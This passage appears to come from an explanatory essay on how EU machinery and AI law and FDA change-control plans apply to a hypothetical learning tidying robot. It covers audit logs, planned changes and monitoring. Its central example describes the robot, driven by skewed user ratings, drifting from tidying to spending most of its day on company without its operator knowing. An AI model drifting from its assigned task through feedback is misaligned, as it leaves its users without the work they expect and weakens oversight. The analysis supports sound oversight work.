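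A less noticed requirement might have helped more than any of these. Where relevant, manufacturers must adapt self-evolving machines to communicate their planned actions to operators in an understandable way, such as what they will do and why. This would have warned the resident about the effect of her ratings, and she could have objected in the sixth week.

The Regulation also sets a high threshold for treating a changed machine as new. A modification is substantial only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it then calls for significant new protection, such as guards that require changes to the safety control system or measures to keep the machine stable. The tidying robot needs no new guards because it has moved from the hallway to a chair, so where this definition applies, it would remain the same product after thirty weeks and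 its manufacturer would not need to have it reassessed.

### Which robots count as "self-evolving"

The Machinery Regulation may not apply to the tidying robot. It excludes household appliances intended for domestic use if they already fall under the EU's directives on electrical or radio equipment, such as a washing machine with Wi-Fi (recital 18). A robot that tidies a flat is arguably an appliance, like a robot vacuum cleaner, although a court might hesitate to say this of a machine that walks, lifts and talks. The same robot leased to a hotel would not be excluded, because it would not be intended for domestic use. If the exclusion applies, the rules on self-evolving behaviour would protect a hotel guest but not the resident of the flat. The EU's general product safety rules, which require companies to consider a product's learning functions, might fill part of the gap, but they are much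 less detailed.

The Regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is also disputed whether the term covers a robot that did all its learning before sale. On a broad reading it does, because the robot's logic was learned rather than written by an engineer. The Regulation's list of safety components gives this reading some support, since it includes components with self-evolving behaviour "using machine learning approaches" and does not specify when the learning takes place.

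On a narrow reading, only machines that keep changing in use are self-evolving. This fits the ordinary meaning of the word better. It also fits the duty to assess how a machine's behaviour may evolve during its lifecycle, and recital 12, which describes machinery that can learn to perform new actions. *The new machinery regulation is published*, by CEMA, the trade association for makers of agricultural machinery, says that the risk assessment for these machines must account for their behaviour after they reach the market. That is consistent with the narrow reading but does not exclude the other.

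The answer matters most to makers of humanoids with frozen policies, who have to meet the requirements on defined tasks, recording and correction only under the broad reading. The narrow reading therefore gives manufacturers another reason to freeze their robots' policies. The tidying robot would count as self-evolving under either reading.

The term also determines who checks the machine. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six higher-risk categories of product that an outside body must assess, including self-evolving safety components that use machine learning. Software that learns to recognise a person and stop the robot's arm might count as such a component. The software behind the star panel would not, because it performs no safety function, even though whether anyone clears the hallway depends on it.

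### Changes approved in advance

The EU's AI Act avoids the dispute over "self-evolving" by defining an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Recital 12 explains adaptiveness as a capacity to learn, which lets the system change while in use. Because of the word "may", a frozen policy can also be an AI system. But most of the Act's duties on learning apply only to high-risk systems, and the tidying robot is probably not one.

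Article 15 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning to reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. The tidying robot's adaptive interface could create such a loop, at least if "biased" covers bias towards an activity as well as bias against a group of people.

A provider can also plan changes in advance, so that they do not count as substantial modifications. Its documentation has to describe in detail both the changes and the technical means of keeping the system within the law. For example, a provider could plan for a robot to learn how a household arranges its cupboards and what it likes to talk about, while always spending at least 70% of its working time tidying. A plan that said only that the robot "will adapt to its users" should not be enough, because nobody could use it to tell a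 planned change from an unplanned one.

For changes that nobody planned, the Act relies on monitoring. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how the systems perform throughout their lifetime. Providers can do this without predicting which changes will occur, so monitoring is a sensible complement to the rules on planning.

The 2026 amendments to the AI Act postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They also provided that the Act's requirements for AI in machines are to apply mainly through the machinery rules instead of directly. The wording of the Machinery Regulation may therefore matter more for robots than that of the AI Act.

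The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more demanding system for medical software. When a manufacturer applies to sell a device, it can include a "predetermined change control plan". The plan describes each intended change, sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release it, and assesses its benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again, as long as it follows the plan. Under the AI Act, by contrast, many providers assess their own systems, so perhaps no outsider has judged whether the planned changes are acceptable.

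In guidance finalised in December 2024, the FDA expects planned changes to stay within the device's intended use. It also asks manufacturers to specify whether a change will be the same on every device or adapted to each hospital or patient, and whether the software will make the change automatically. A comparable plan for the tidying robot could include learning what goes in which cupboard, but not taking on a new kind of work, however well the manufacturer had tested it. The manufacturer would also have to disclose before the first sale that its robots would come to differ from one another.

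A regulator would need a large staff to examine every home robot this closely, and risks such as an untidy flat are too minor to justify that. As with any plan, reviewers can also judge only the kinds of change that somebody thought to include. But companies could use such plans without a regulator. A leasing company could ask for one before buying a thousand robots, and a court could later compare it with what the robots did.

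### What a log must contain

Nguyen and colleagues note that there is no agreed way to audit a change after a robot has made it. Without both a record of what changed and a standard to compare it with, they think it will remain unclear whether the manufacturer, the operator or the learning mechanism is responsible for a resulting injury.

The Machinery Regulation requires a machine to collect evidence of any modification to its software or configuration. Manufacturers must also enable a log of interventions and safety software versions for five years after each upload, and self-evolving machines must keep data on safety-related decisions for one year. Companies keep these last two sets of records only to show national authorities, on request, that the machine complies. A robot could meet all these requirements and still have no record of which ratings moved it towards the chair.

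To show whose input produced a change, a log needs rather different entries.

| Entry | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Each rating, with its time, what the robot was doing and the rater's role | Whether the resident, a visitor or a technician taught the robot |
| Everything the robot offered, including what people refused | Whether people preferred company or merely heard about it more often |
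| Instructions and stored notes, with the author of each | Whether somebody asked for the change or the robot wrote it down itself |
| Each update, with a saved copy from before it and the data behind it | When the behaviour changed, and in response to what |
| Software releases and the settings of the learning procedure | What the manufacturer contributed |
| Hours spent on each activity every week | When the change became visible |
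| Warnings that the robot sent, and who opened them | Who knew about it and could have acted |

An investigator can also use the saved copies to rerun the updates without one person's input and see whether that input caused the change. Suppose the visiting grandchild gave 60 of every 100 ratings for company, always five stars, and the resident's other 40 averaged two and a half. The combined average is four stars, as in the worked example, and company takes up more than 95.5% of the day by the thirtieth week. Without the grandchild's ratings, company averages two and a half stars against three for tidying, and its share shrinks to less than 0.3%.

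The investigator should then restore his ratings and change the design instead. Reserving part of the day for tidying would also have prevented the drift, so the log shows what each party could have prevented, but not how to divide responsibility between the taps and the design. It also clears the resident, whom everyone might otherwise have suspected.

This method can mislead when several causes would each have been enough to produce the change. If two residents both loved the robot's company, leaving out either one's ratings might change nothing, and neither would seem to have had any influence. The investigator has to leave out both to see their effect. A rerun is also less exact for a real robot than for the worked example, because a robot that updated differently in the second week would have behaved differently in the third and received different ratings. After the first few updates,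 the investigator depends on a simulation of what the household would have done.

Nguyen and colleagues note that changes outside the model's weights are easier to audit than changes to them. Comparing the weights with a saved copy shows that they have changed, but not what the change means.

These entries don't need a recording of what the resident said. "Conversation, 40 minutes, five stars, resident" is enough to trace the drift. Even that reveals a good deal about a lonely person's day, and the household should be able to see the log. The manufacturer should not hold the only copy, because it has an interest in what the log contains. It could send the leasing company a dated digital fingerprint of each week's entries, a short code that stops matching if anyone later alters them. The leasing company could then detect tampering without reading the entries.

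The log also has to be kept long enough. Under the AI Act, providers and deployers of high-risk systems must keep automatic logs for at least six months. The tidying robot's drift took thirty weeks, or almost seven months. A company that kept only the minimum would already have deleted the logs from the first few weeks, when the robot was making its earliest offers and a handful of answers could still have sent it back to the hallway.
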